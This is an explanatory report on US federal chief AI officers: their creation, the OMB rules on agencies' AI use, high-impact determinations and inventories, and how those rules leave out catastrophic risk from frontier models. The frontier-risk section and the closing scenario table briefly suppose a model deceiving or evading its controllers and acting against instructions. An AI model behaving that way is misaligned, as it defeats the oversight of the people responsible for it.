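# Chief AI Officers in US Government Agencies: Governing the Use of AI and Governing Its Catastrophic Risks

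## What a chief AI officer is and how the post began

Each US federal agency must name a chief AI officer to promote and oversee its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden created the post by executive order in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, but about ten weeks later his administration told agencies to keep their officers.

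Some chief AI officers now have a different title. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". By mid-October the Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission each had a chief super intelligence officer, according to GovCIO Media's regularly updated roster, *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The State Department extended the new wording to official titles but kept the old terms in legal language, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's (2026) *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. Writers on AI usually reserve "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human. The renamed officers have the same job as before, with no special responsibility for such machines.

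### Agencies, the Office of Management and Budget, and the force of a rule

A federal agency is a unit of the executive branch, the part of the government that answers to the president. The term covers large departments such as State and the Treasury, free-standing bodies such as the space agency NASA, and independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. For chief AI officers, a statutory definition sets the exact boundary. It also includes the military departments, government corporations and the Executive Office of the President. It excludes the Government Accountability Office (which audits the executive branch for Congress), the Federal Election Commission, and the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories. It also excludes facilities that the government owns but contractors run, including national defense research laboratories such as Los Alamos, the nuclear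 weapons laboratory.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is part of the White House. It prepares the president's budget and directs how agencies buy goods and services, keep records, secure their computers and, since 2020, use AI.

Rules for agencies vary in strength. A statute is an act of Congress and stands until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, but they are accepted as part of presidential power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, a valid order has the force of law until Congress, a president or a court undoes it. Presidents readily undo one another's orders. George H. W. Bush required federal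 contractors to tell their workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

An OMB memorandum ranks below both. It is an instruction from OMB's director to the heads of agencies, and a later director can replace it. It binds agencies, but members of the public cannot enforce it in court. It also does not directly bind the companies that sell AI to the government. To reach them, officials have to write its terms into procurement regulations or contracts.

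### From "responsible officials" to chief AI officers

The post has a precursor in Executive Order 13960, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), which Trump signed on December 3, 2020, near the end of his first term. The order set out nine principles for agencies' use of AI, including that the AI be lawful, accurate, secure and open to public scrutiny. It gave each agency 30 days to name one or more "responsible official(s)" who would coordinate its work on the principles and approve its plans for fixing or retiring any AI that broke them. The order gave these officials no rank or title. It did not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or the independent regulators.

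In the same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies use AI but did not create the post of chief AI officer. Because of this requirement, OMB would issue a memorandum on the subject under any president.

The post began with Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Most of the order concerned other matters, but its tenth section gave OMB 60 days to convene a council on agencies' use of AI and 150 days to issue guidance. Each agency would then have to designate a "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer" within 60 days of the guidance. The new officer inherited the duties of the 2020 officials and took on the broader duties of coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the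 risks of that use.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as memorandum M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, the last day allowed. Several agencies had already appointed officers. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had appointed its chief data scientist, Zach Whitman, in November 2023. OMB told these agencies to consider whether to give their officer more authority or appoint someone new. By July 2024, at least 57 agencies had officers, according to *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute.

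Trump revoked Biden's order in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and three days later signed a replacement on AI, Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The chief AI officers remained, partly for a legal reason. Brookings points out that the repeal nullified Biden's order but did not address what agencies had already done under it. That included M-24-10, which stayed in force until OMB withdrew it.

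OMB did so on April 3, 2025, and issued a replacement. M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gave every agency head 60 days to "retain or designate" a chief AI officer. The tone had changed, with Director Russell Vought wanting officers who would "champion their agency's AI goals" and a good deal in the memorandum about bureaucratic bottlenecks. The structure had changed much less, and Brookings found the continuity between the two memoranda more striking than the differences. The office is probably fairly secure politically, since two administrations with opposed views of AI policy both wanted it.

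The post of chief AI officer has a weaker legal basis than the yearly list of AI uses that agencies must publish and the compliance plans they must file. M-25-21 cites acts of Congress for those two requirements, but the passage that sets up the officers cites Trump's orders of 2020 and January 2025. An OMB director could therefore, in principle, reshape or drop the post by issuing another memorandum, without a vote in Congress.

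### Who must have one, and at what rank

The requirement covers more agencies than either of the executive orders that led to it. Trump's 2020 order and Biden's 2023 order both exempted the independent regulators, but OMB's memoranda cover them because the AI in Government Act's definition of "agency" includes them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Trade Commission must therefore have chief AI officers. So must the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, although some of the detailed requirements do not apply to it or to the intelligence agencies.

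A chief AI officer's required rank depends on the size of the agency. The two dozen largest are called "CFO Act agencies", after a 1990 law that gave them chief financial officers. Their chief AI officers must hold a post in the Senior Executive Service, the tier of managers just below the president's appointees, or one of equivalent standing. For other agencies, M-24-10 set the minimum rank at grade 15, the top of the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff. M-25-21 lowered it to grade 14. At any agency, the officer must be senior enough to deal regularly with the leadership, including the deputy secretary, who is a department's second in command. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days if the officer changes or the post falls vacant.

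Instead of hiring someone, an agency's head may give the title to an existing official, such as the chief information officer (who runs the agency's computing) or the chief data officer, provided that this person has "significant expertise in AI". M-24-10 also required AI specifically to be a primary part of the job at the largest agencies, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general", but the matching passage of M-25-21 has no such condition.

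Many agencies combine the post with other senior jobs. GovCIO Media lists Brian Epley as both chief information officer and chief AI officer at the Commerce Department, and Mangala Kuppa as both at Labor. Christopher Alvares at Agriculture is also the chief data officer. At the Environmental Protection Agency, Niki Maslin is chief AI officer, chief technology officer and deputy director of an office. This makes sense because someone who already controls an agency's systems and data can get things done. It also makes AI one duty among several for many of these officers.

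Turnover has been high. In the October 2026 roster, the officers at State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs and several other agencies were serving in an acting capacity. The outlet could not name an officer at the departments of Energy, Justice, Homeland Security, or Housing and Urban Development. Those posts were not necessarily empty. At Homeland Security and at Housing, for instance, the outlet knew who had become chief information officer but not whether that person was also the chief AI officer. If a reporter who covers federal technology could not identify these officers, a member of the public would probably struggle too.

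### The Chief AI Officer Council

The officers meet in the Chief AI Officer Council, where they share templates and technical resources and coordinate how agencies develop and use AI. Biden's 2023 order set up the first version of the Council, with OMB's director as chair and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as vice-chair. Until agencies had named their officers, officials at about the level of assistant secretary served in their place. In M-25-21, OMB gave itself 90 days to convene the Council on new terms.

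Under those terms, the members are the chief AI officers of the CFO Act agencies and representatives of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. The chair may add other agencies, but an officer at a small agency has no automatic seat. The *Leadership & Members* page on the website of the CAIO Council (CAIO is the usual abbreviation for the post) lists 21 departments and agencies. The list omits the Social Security Administration and the Small Business Administration, though both are CFO Act agencies.

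OMB's director may chair the Council or delegate the role to a senior OMB official. In practice it has gone to the federal chief information officer, who oversees information technology across the government. The CAIO Council's *About CAIOC* page uses that title for the chair, while its membership page uses "Federal Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer". Gregory Barbaccia held both titles. *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in July 2026 that he was about to leave, and quoted an OMB spokesperson who praised his work "as Federal CIO and Chief AI Officer". The same overlap exists inside the agencies, and it suggests that the Council is a management body, most like the councils for information technology and for data.

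The Council will end on April 3, 2030, five years after OMB issued M-25-21, unless OMB's director extends it. The memorandum sets no such limit for the officers.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

These officers oversee AI ranging from chatbots for office work to programs that read medical scans. Much of the public argument about AI is narrower and concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program, reason and act across many fields. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them. A frontier model from two years ago is an ordinary one today. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, uses the term in a section headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment".

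People who worry about these models most often name three dangers:

- A model could give someone with little training the help they need to make a biological or chemical weapon.
- A model could find and exploit flaws in software automatically, and so make possible cyberattacks on the scale of a national bank system or power grid.
- A model could deceive or evade the people meant to control it, and go on acting in ways that they cannot stop.

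Each is a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the failure of services a whole country depends on. Frontier risk is the chance of such harm from what a frontier model can do or help others do, whether or not any government agency uses the model.

The people who designed the post knew all this. All three dangers appear in Biden's 2023 order, in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model": a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous use. The chief AI officer appears 24 pages later in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and is responsible for "managing risks from their agency's use of AI".

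The president's drafters covered both the dangers and the officer in the same document. Since then, the government has filled the post in dozens of agencies, given the officers senior rank and access to agency leaders, and put the most important of them on a shared council. Is any of these officers accountable for the risks of frontier models?

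## What a chief AI officer decides

M-25-21 gives a chief AI officer power only over the agency's own use of AI, and other people make most of those decisions. The officials who run a program choose its AI tools, and the Office of Management and Budget wants staff "at the lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept each tool's risks. The chief AI officer sets the process they follow. The officer personally decides whether to overrule a colleague who has classed a use as not high-impact, whether a pilot may go ahead without the usual safeguards, and whether to waive a safeguard for a particular system.

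### Advising, coordinating and keeping the inventory

Much of the job is giving advice. The officer is the agency head's senior adviser on AI, tells the head and the chief financial officer what resources M-25-21 will require, and advises on preparing the workforce. The officer also helps to track AI spending, works with other officials to keep the agency's use of AI legal, makes sure the agency shares its custom-written AI code and data, and represents it on councils, standards bodies and international groups.

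At the CFO Act agencies, the officer is also vice-chair of an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official. The board must include people responsible for information technology, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. M-25-21 lists no decisions that need the board's approval. Agencies had until early July 2025 to convene their boards. More than a year later, the Small Business Administration's inspector general said the agency needed one, according to the trade publication FedScoop in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

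The officer maintains the agency's yearly list of AI uses, called the use case inventory, which goes to OMB. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their uses. Each entry describes one use of AI, such as a Veterans Affairs system that helps to review colonoscopy results. The inventory covers planned, piloted, active and retired uses, but generally leaves out research unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency itself. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form instead of entry by entry.

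The accuracy of an AI inventory depends on what colleagues tell the officer, and some offices are unsure what to report. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently disclosed its uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026).

### The high-impact test

The officer must also establish a process for deciding which uses are high-impact, because the minimum practices apply only to those. The test has two parts. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of the following:

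- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

Putting a person in charge of the decision does not settle the matter. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

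M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They fall into four broad fields.

| Field | Uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, government buildings, emergency services, food safety and traffic control; movements of robots, vehicles and machinery that could seriously injure people; attack or active defense that could do so; work with hazardous chemicals or biological agents; design, construction or testing of equipment and public works whose failure would be dangerous |
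| Health care | Medical functions of devices; diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment; allocation of care under public insurance; control of health-insurance costs and underwriting |
| Security, policing and borders | Access to government facilities; sanctions and trade controls; removal or hiding of protected speech; law enforcement work such as identifying suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media and informing bail or parole decisions; risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay; biometric identification of people in public places |
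| Services and jobs | Eligibility for benefits, loans, public housing and other critical services, including fraud detection; terms of federal employment, from pre-employment screening to dismissal; translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision |

Read literally, the presumption is a little circular, since it concerns AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. In practice, officials first check whether a use falls into one of the categories, then ask whether the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision. An official who concludes that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The chief AI officer may reopen any such decision at any time and rule that the use is high-impact.

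### The minimum practices

For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model may query it and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
2. Write an impact assessment. It must cover the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. A reviewer from the agency who did not help to develop the AI must examine the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
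3. Monitor the AI in use for poor performance, security problems and harm to people's rights, including any that arise because the system or its setting has changed.
4. Train the people who operate the AI to interpret its output and manage its risks.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability that suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people whom a decision harms a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
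7. Let users and the public comment on the AI, where appropriate, and take account of what they say.

If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI, but the requirements leave a lot of room for judgment. Several apply only "where feasible" or "when appropriate", sometimes for good reason, because an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could approve the action. The independent reviewer works for the agency, and nobody outside it has to approve the result, although OMB can ask for the documentation. The chief AI officer is responsible for overseeing compliance, so much depends on how carefully the officer checks it.

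### Pilots and waivers

A pilot project is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies that it may go forward. The agency must keep a central record of the certification, let people opt in or out when possible, and still apply the practices where practicable. M-25-21 does not specify a maximum number of users or a maximum length for a pilot.

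The officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a specific system. The officer must first assess that system in its context and find in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision. Each waiver needs a new certification every year, and the officer may revoke it at any time. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB. The agency must also publish a summary. M-25-21 does not require OMB's prior approval, so OMB can learn of a waiver after it has taken effect.

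Agencies seem to use waivers rarely. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described one in April 2026, in which the Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos. But the department's inventory labeled the tool "not high-impact", so it should not have needed a waiver. Agencies can avoid the practices more easily by concluding that a use is not high-impact.

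### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a department wants software to read résumés and match them against the minimum qualifications for a job. The chief AI officer adds the use to the inventory. Pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the department must treat the software as such unless an official documents that its output is not a principal basis for the hiring decision.

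The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, thought that agencies were too quick to accept the high-impact label. In the blog post *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer described them as "overly cautious" and complained that the government took 87 days on average to hire someone. On August 27, 2026, OPM's director advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that several common uses, including résumé screening under certain conditions, are generally not high-impact. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but it is only advice. Each agency still decides for itself whether a use is high-impact, and M-25-21 prevails if the memo conflicts with it.

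For Kupor, whether a use of AI is high-impact depends on what justifies the decision. Suppose that software finds and summarizes the relevant parts of an application, with references to the original documents, and an authorized official then reviews the whole file and bases the decision on it. This use is generally not high-impact, because the official's own review justifies the decision. If officials merely approve the summaries, the same software is high-impact.

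Kupor applies the same reasoning to more influential software, which proposes rejecting applicants or scores and ranks them. Its use may still not be high-impact if an official checks its reasons against the applications. For scores, the official must be able to trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own responses. If nobody can trace the scores, the use is probably high-impact even when a person certifies the results.

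The department's official now sends a written determination to the chief AI officer. If the determination is "not high-impact" and the officer lets it stand, the minimum practices do not apply. Other laws still require the department to validate its selection methods, apply veterans' preference correctly, accommodate applicants with disabilities, protect applicants' data and keep records that an auditor can check.

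If the software is high-impact, the department must also test it, perhaps on old applications whose outcomes it knows, and write an impact assessment for an independent colleague to review. Once the software is running, the department must watch for problems such as wrongly rejecting qualified applicants from a particular group. It must train its personnel staff, keep a person accountable for decisions, collect feedback, and give rejected applicants a human review and a way to appeal when appropriate. Alternatively, the chief AI officer could certify a small trial as a pilot or waive one of these practices. Kupor's memo includes a waiver request template with blanks for the practice and the reason.

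Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) deployed an AI résumé screener in January 2026, labeled it high-impact, and had retired it by July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Under Kupor's later interpretation, a similar tool might not be high-impact if officials reviewed the applications independently.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The objection is serious because the exemption depends on careful human review, and a large part of the software's appeal is that it saves people that work. Officials will save little time if they study every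 application in full, and if they rely on the summary instead, they have probably made it a principal basis for the decision.

Staff shortages make the second outcome more likely. An information technology official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A chief AI officer who sees only a written determination cannot easily tell whether the review it describes takes place. Kupor tells agencies to check accuracy by sampling, which would help if agencies followed that instruction.

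### What agencies have reported

The latest consolidated inventory, which OMB published on April 14, 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The 2025 total was about 69% higher than the 2,133 for 2024 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). Some of the increase came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told FedScoop that it had begun to include research and development uses it had not listed before (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

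Agencies marked 445 AI uses as high-impact, or 12.3% of the total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In 2024, when the labels were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", they had marked 351, or 16.5%. NASA's many additions were mostly research, so the lower share does not prove that agencies were avoiding the label. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses gained the label.

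In more than half of the 32 downgrades, the agency said the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision. The test in M-25-21 is "a principal basis", and a decision can have more than one. Officials who apply the narrower wording may be exempting uses that the rule covers.

The inventory lists another 110 uses that agencies presumed were high-impact but then determined were not, often for the same reason. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover far more uses, including the careful version of the résumé software, but agencies would find it harder to argue that a use falls outside it.

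Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and checked their inventories around the deadline, and found widely varying results.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said that it had paused or ended every use that fell short; listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
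| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Met some requirements for two high-impact uses but gave no information on appeals; retired a third |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use; removed the label from a records system |
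| Energy | Removed the label from two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

In its April analysis, Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Where an entry is blank, the safeguard may still exist, but the public cannot check.

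The most contentious uses are at the Department of Homeland Security. They include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by matching their biometric data against a database. FedScoop reported that the department was already using the app when its January 2026 inventory showed several of the minimum practices incomplete. The department did not publish an update until July, more than three months after the deadline.

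The July update filled in most of the missing entries for the department's more than 50 high-impact uses, but it also reclassified some uses so that the rules no longer covered them. Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity service for travelers and deleted the information about its safeguards, without giving a reason. ICE moved a license plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been in operation since September 2025. A pilot is exempt only if the chief AI officer has certified it, but FedScoop found no justification in the inventory for the change. The department did reclassify one airport screening tool as high-impact. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards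 of transparency.

M-25-21 requires an agency that misses the deadline to stop using the AI. It sets no other penalty, and the agency itself has to carry this one out.

### National security systems

These rules do not cover AI that is part of a national security system, meaning a government information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar work. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices on their other systems, though OMB encourages them to comply.

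In October 2024, the Biden administration wrote separate rules for national security systems in National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework. The framework prohibited certain uses of AI and set out concrete steps to protect people's rights, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, a critical commentary from the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

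Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a new policy on AI in these systems that is as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate. He also gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

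NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. EPIC objects that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect rights in practice. The memorandum assigns no duties to chief AI officers, so any role for them in this field would have to come from the new policy or from the agencies themselves.

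## Risk from using AI and risk from the model itself

The inventories, waivers and minimum practices address use risk, the chance that an agency harms people's rights or safety by relying on an AI system's output. They do not cover frontier risk, the danger from what a frontier model can do or help others do, although a single model can pose both risks.

### What each risk depends on

Use risk arises when an agency's decision or action depends on an AI output. In M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote that the risks it was addressing "result from any reliance on AI outputs" in an agency's decisions or actions. This included slight reliance, where an output only informs an official, and heavy reliance, where it carries out the action with nobody in between. OMB was worried that such reliance could make an agency's work less effective, safe, fair, transparent or lawful. It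 described these risks as "a subset of AI risks".

Frontier risk requires only the existence of a capable model that can do serious damage itself or be used to do so. No agency has to buy the model or even know about it.

When something goes wrong, the last resort in M-25-21 is to stop using the AI, which eliminates use risk. A benefits office that switches off a faulty program will make no more bad decisions with it. But if every federal agency stopped using a frontier model, the frontier risk would be almost the same, because the developer and its other customers would still have the model.

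Use risk can be any size, whereas frontier risk is very large by definition. If an agency relied on AI to operate the gates of a dam, a mistake could flood a town and drown its residents. This would be use risk because the danger would come from how the agency used the AI, which might be a simple program that only predicts water levels. OMB presumes that safety-critical functions of dams and other infrastructure are high-impact, so its rules cover some possible disasters.

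The two risks differ in whether the harm depends on an agency relying on the AI. Either can arise when the AI works properly. A model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions for a weapon has done what its user asked, and an agency's face recognition software can invade people's privacy even if it identifies everyone in a crowd correctly.

### What M-25-21 leaves out

M-25-21 applies to AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, including through others who act on their behalf. In Section 1(b), the Office of Management and Budget excludes four activities:

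- regulatory actions that set law or policy for uses of AI outside the agencies
- assessments of an AI application because its provider is, or might become, the target of a regulatory enforcement, law enforcement or national security action
- the development of metrics, methods and standards for testing AI, where the general public or the government as a whole will use them
- the use of AI for basic or applied research, unless the purpose is to develop a particular AI application for the agency

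Rules, assessments and testing standards are also the main tools a government has against frontier risk. To find out whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, officials first need a reliable test. M-25-21 does not cover designing that test if other agencies and companies will also use it. If the results are alarming, officials might open a national security investigation of the developer, or a regulator might write a rule for all developers, but M-25-21 would not govern either step.

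M-24-10 had the same exclusions but was more explicit about testing. In it, the Office of Management and Budget gave as examples "standards or testing methodologies for evaluating or red-teaming AI capabilities". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses, and it is one of the main ways to find out whether a frontier model is dangerous. M-25-21 keeps the exclusion but drops the examples.

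The exclusions still allow agencies to do this work under other laws, with other officials in charge. M-24-10 gave chief AI officers a small part in it, which was to share relevant information with colleagues who worked on the agency's major AI policies. An officer could therefore know a lot about the agency's plans for regulating AI without having any authority over them.

#### The same tool, inside and outside the rules

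OMB explains the exclusion for assessments in a footnote. M-25-21 does not apply to an AI tool when an agency is examining it to find out whether it breaks the law, but the memo does apply if the agency uses that same tool to assess somebody else.

Suppose a company sells software for detecting false claims in advertisements, and the Federal Trade Commission suspects that the software does not work and that the company has deceived its customers. The commission's investigators test the software on sample advertisements. M-25-21 does not cover this testing, because the software is the subject of the investigation. If the commission later clears the company and buys the same software, unchanged, to look for false claims in other companies' advertisements, M-25-21 will cover it.

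This rule is sensible, since it would be odd for investigators to write an impact assessment for a product they were not planning to deploy, or to ask its users for feedback before they could test it. The rule also shows how little the memorandum has to do with the AI itself. The scope depends on what the agency is doing with the tool, so nobody could tell from the software alone whether the chief AI officer had any responsibility for it.

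The footnote in M-24-10 brought a tool into scope when an agency used it for "an enforcement or national security action", while the M-25-21 version mentions only enforcement. The change probably has little effect, since the main text still covers AI that an agency uses outside a national security system.

#### Use risk that the rules do not reach

The exclusion for research differs from the other three because it leaves out a risk that would ordinarily count as use risk. A government laboratory that lets a model choose its next experiment relies on the model's output, and the experiment could hurt someone. M-25-21 does not govern that risk unless the laboratory is trying to build an AI application for the agency.

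The separate exclusion for national security systems leaves out even more. When an intelligence analyst relies on AI to identify a target, the risk clearly comes from using AI, and a life may be at stake. In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget accepts that agencies must manage such risks but leaves them to other policies, citing the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence agencies' ethical principles, and the directive on autonomous weapons.

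The chief AI officer's responsibilities therefore cover only part of the risk from using AI. They include most of civilian agencies' everyday uses of AI and little else.

### The memorandum for AI outside government

For AI that other people develop and use, M-25-21 refers agencies to an older memorandum, M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020). That memorandum covers how agencies should approach AI "developed and deployed outside of the Federal government". Vought noted that agencies already used AI in many ways, but excluded that use from the memorandum's scope. He was OMB's director in both 2020 and 2025, and signed both memoranda.

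The two halves began at about the same time. Vought issued M-21-06 on November 17, 2020. Sixteen days later, Trump signed the order on agencies' own use of AI, which provided for "responsible officials". Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called M-21-06's scope reasonable but raised concerns about the memorandum's long-term effect on regulation.

M-21-06 seems like the obvious place to address frontier risk, and parts of it would suit that purpose well. One of its ten principles tells agencies to match their regulatory effort to the consequences "should an AI tool fail, or for that matter succeed". Another tells them to consider malicious uses of AI and, where relevant, national security. A regulator who took both principles seriously would worry about a model that was very good at designing weapons.

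But Vought also wrote that the memorandum "focuses on 'narrow'" AI, meaning systems that learn specialized tasks. In 2020 this described nearly all commercial AI. A frontier model is far from narrow, since it can write a poem, debug a program and explain a chemical reaction. The memorandum adopts a broad statutory definition of AI, so a regulator could argue that its principles also apply to general-purpose models, though Vought was not writing with such models in mind.

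The memorandum's general approach to risk is a further obstacle. It directs agencies to avoid rules that needlessly hamper innovation and to reject "a precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. Agencies need not reduce every foreseeable risk, and they should compare an AI system's expected costs with its benefits and with the risks of doing without it. This comparison works well for an AI that reads X-rays, because people can count its errors, but it is much harder to make for a model with a small and unknown chance of helping to cause an epidemic.

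M-21-06 also gives agencies no new powers. It guides them "to the extent permitted by law", so an agency without authority over AI developers gains none from it. It assigns no work to chief AI officers, who did not exist yet, and leaves coordination to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews draft regulations.

M-25-21 addresses the government's AI and M-21-06 addresses everyone else's, but they leave a large gap for powerful general-purpose models that belong to private companies and that no regulator has clear authority over. This gap includes most frontier models.

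### One model in five situations

Suppose a company releases a frontier model that can write, program and operate other software. A federal department and millions of other customers buy access to it. The model is the same in each of the following situations.

| Situation | Use risk | Frontier risk | Does M-25-21 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides a benefits claim | Yes | Not through this use | Yes, with the minimum practices |
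| The model drafts routine email for staff | Slight | Not through this use | Yes, without the minimum practices |
| A stranger uses the model to plan an attack | No | Yes | No |
| The model acts against instructions inside its developer's systems | No | Yes | No |
| The model acts against instructions inside the department's network | Arguable | Yes | Only in part |

#### The benefits claim and the email

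Agencies must presume that using AI to determine benefits eligibility is high-impact, so the minimum practices apply. The chief AI officer can oversee those practices without asking what else the model can do.

The same requirements would apply to a small program that only scored benefits claims, even though the frontier model can also find flaws in banking software. This is reasonable from the claimants' point of view, because they need to know whether the model reads their applications correctly.

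When the model drafts email, the department has to list the use in its inventory, perhaps in a consolidated entry, and follow the usual rules on privacy, records and security. The minimum practices do not apply, because no significant decision rests on a draft that an employee reads and corrects. In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to keep their precautions "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". Because the standard is intended use, even the most capable model gets the lightest treatment if the department only intends it to draft email.

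#### The stranger's attack

Even if the stranger is using the same model that the department has licensed, the chief AI officer has no duty to find out about the attack and no power to prevent it. Canceling the department's contract would not affect the stranger's access to the model.

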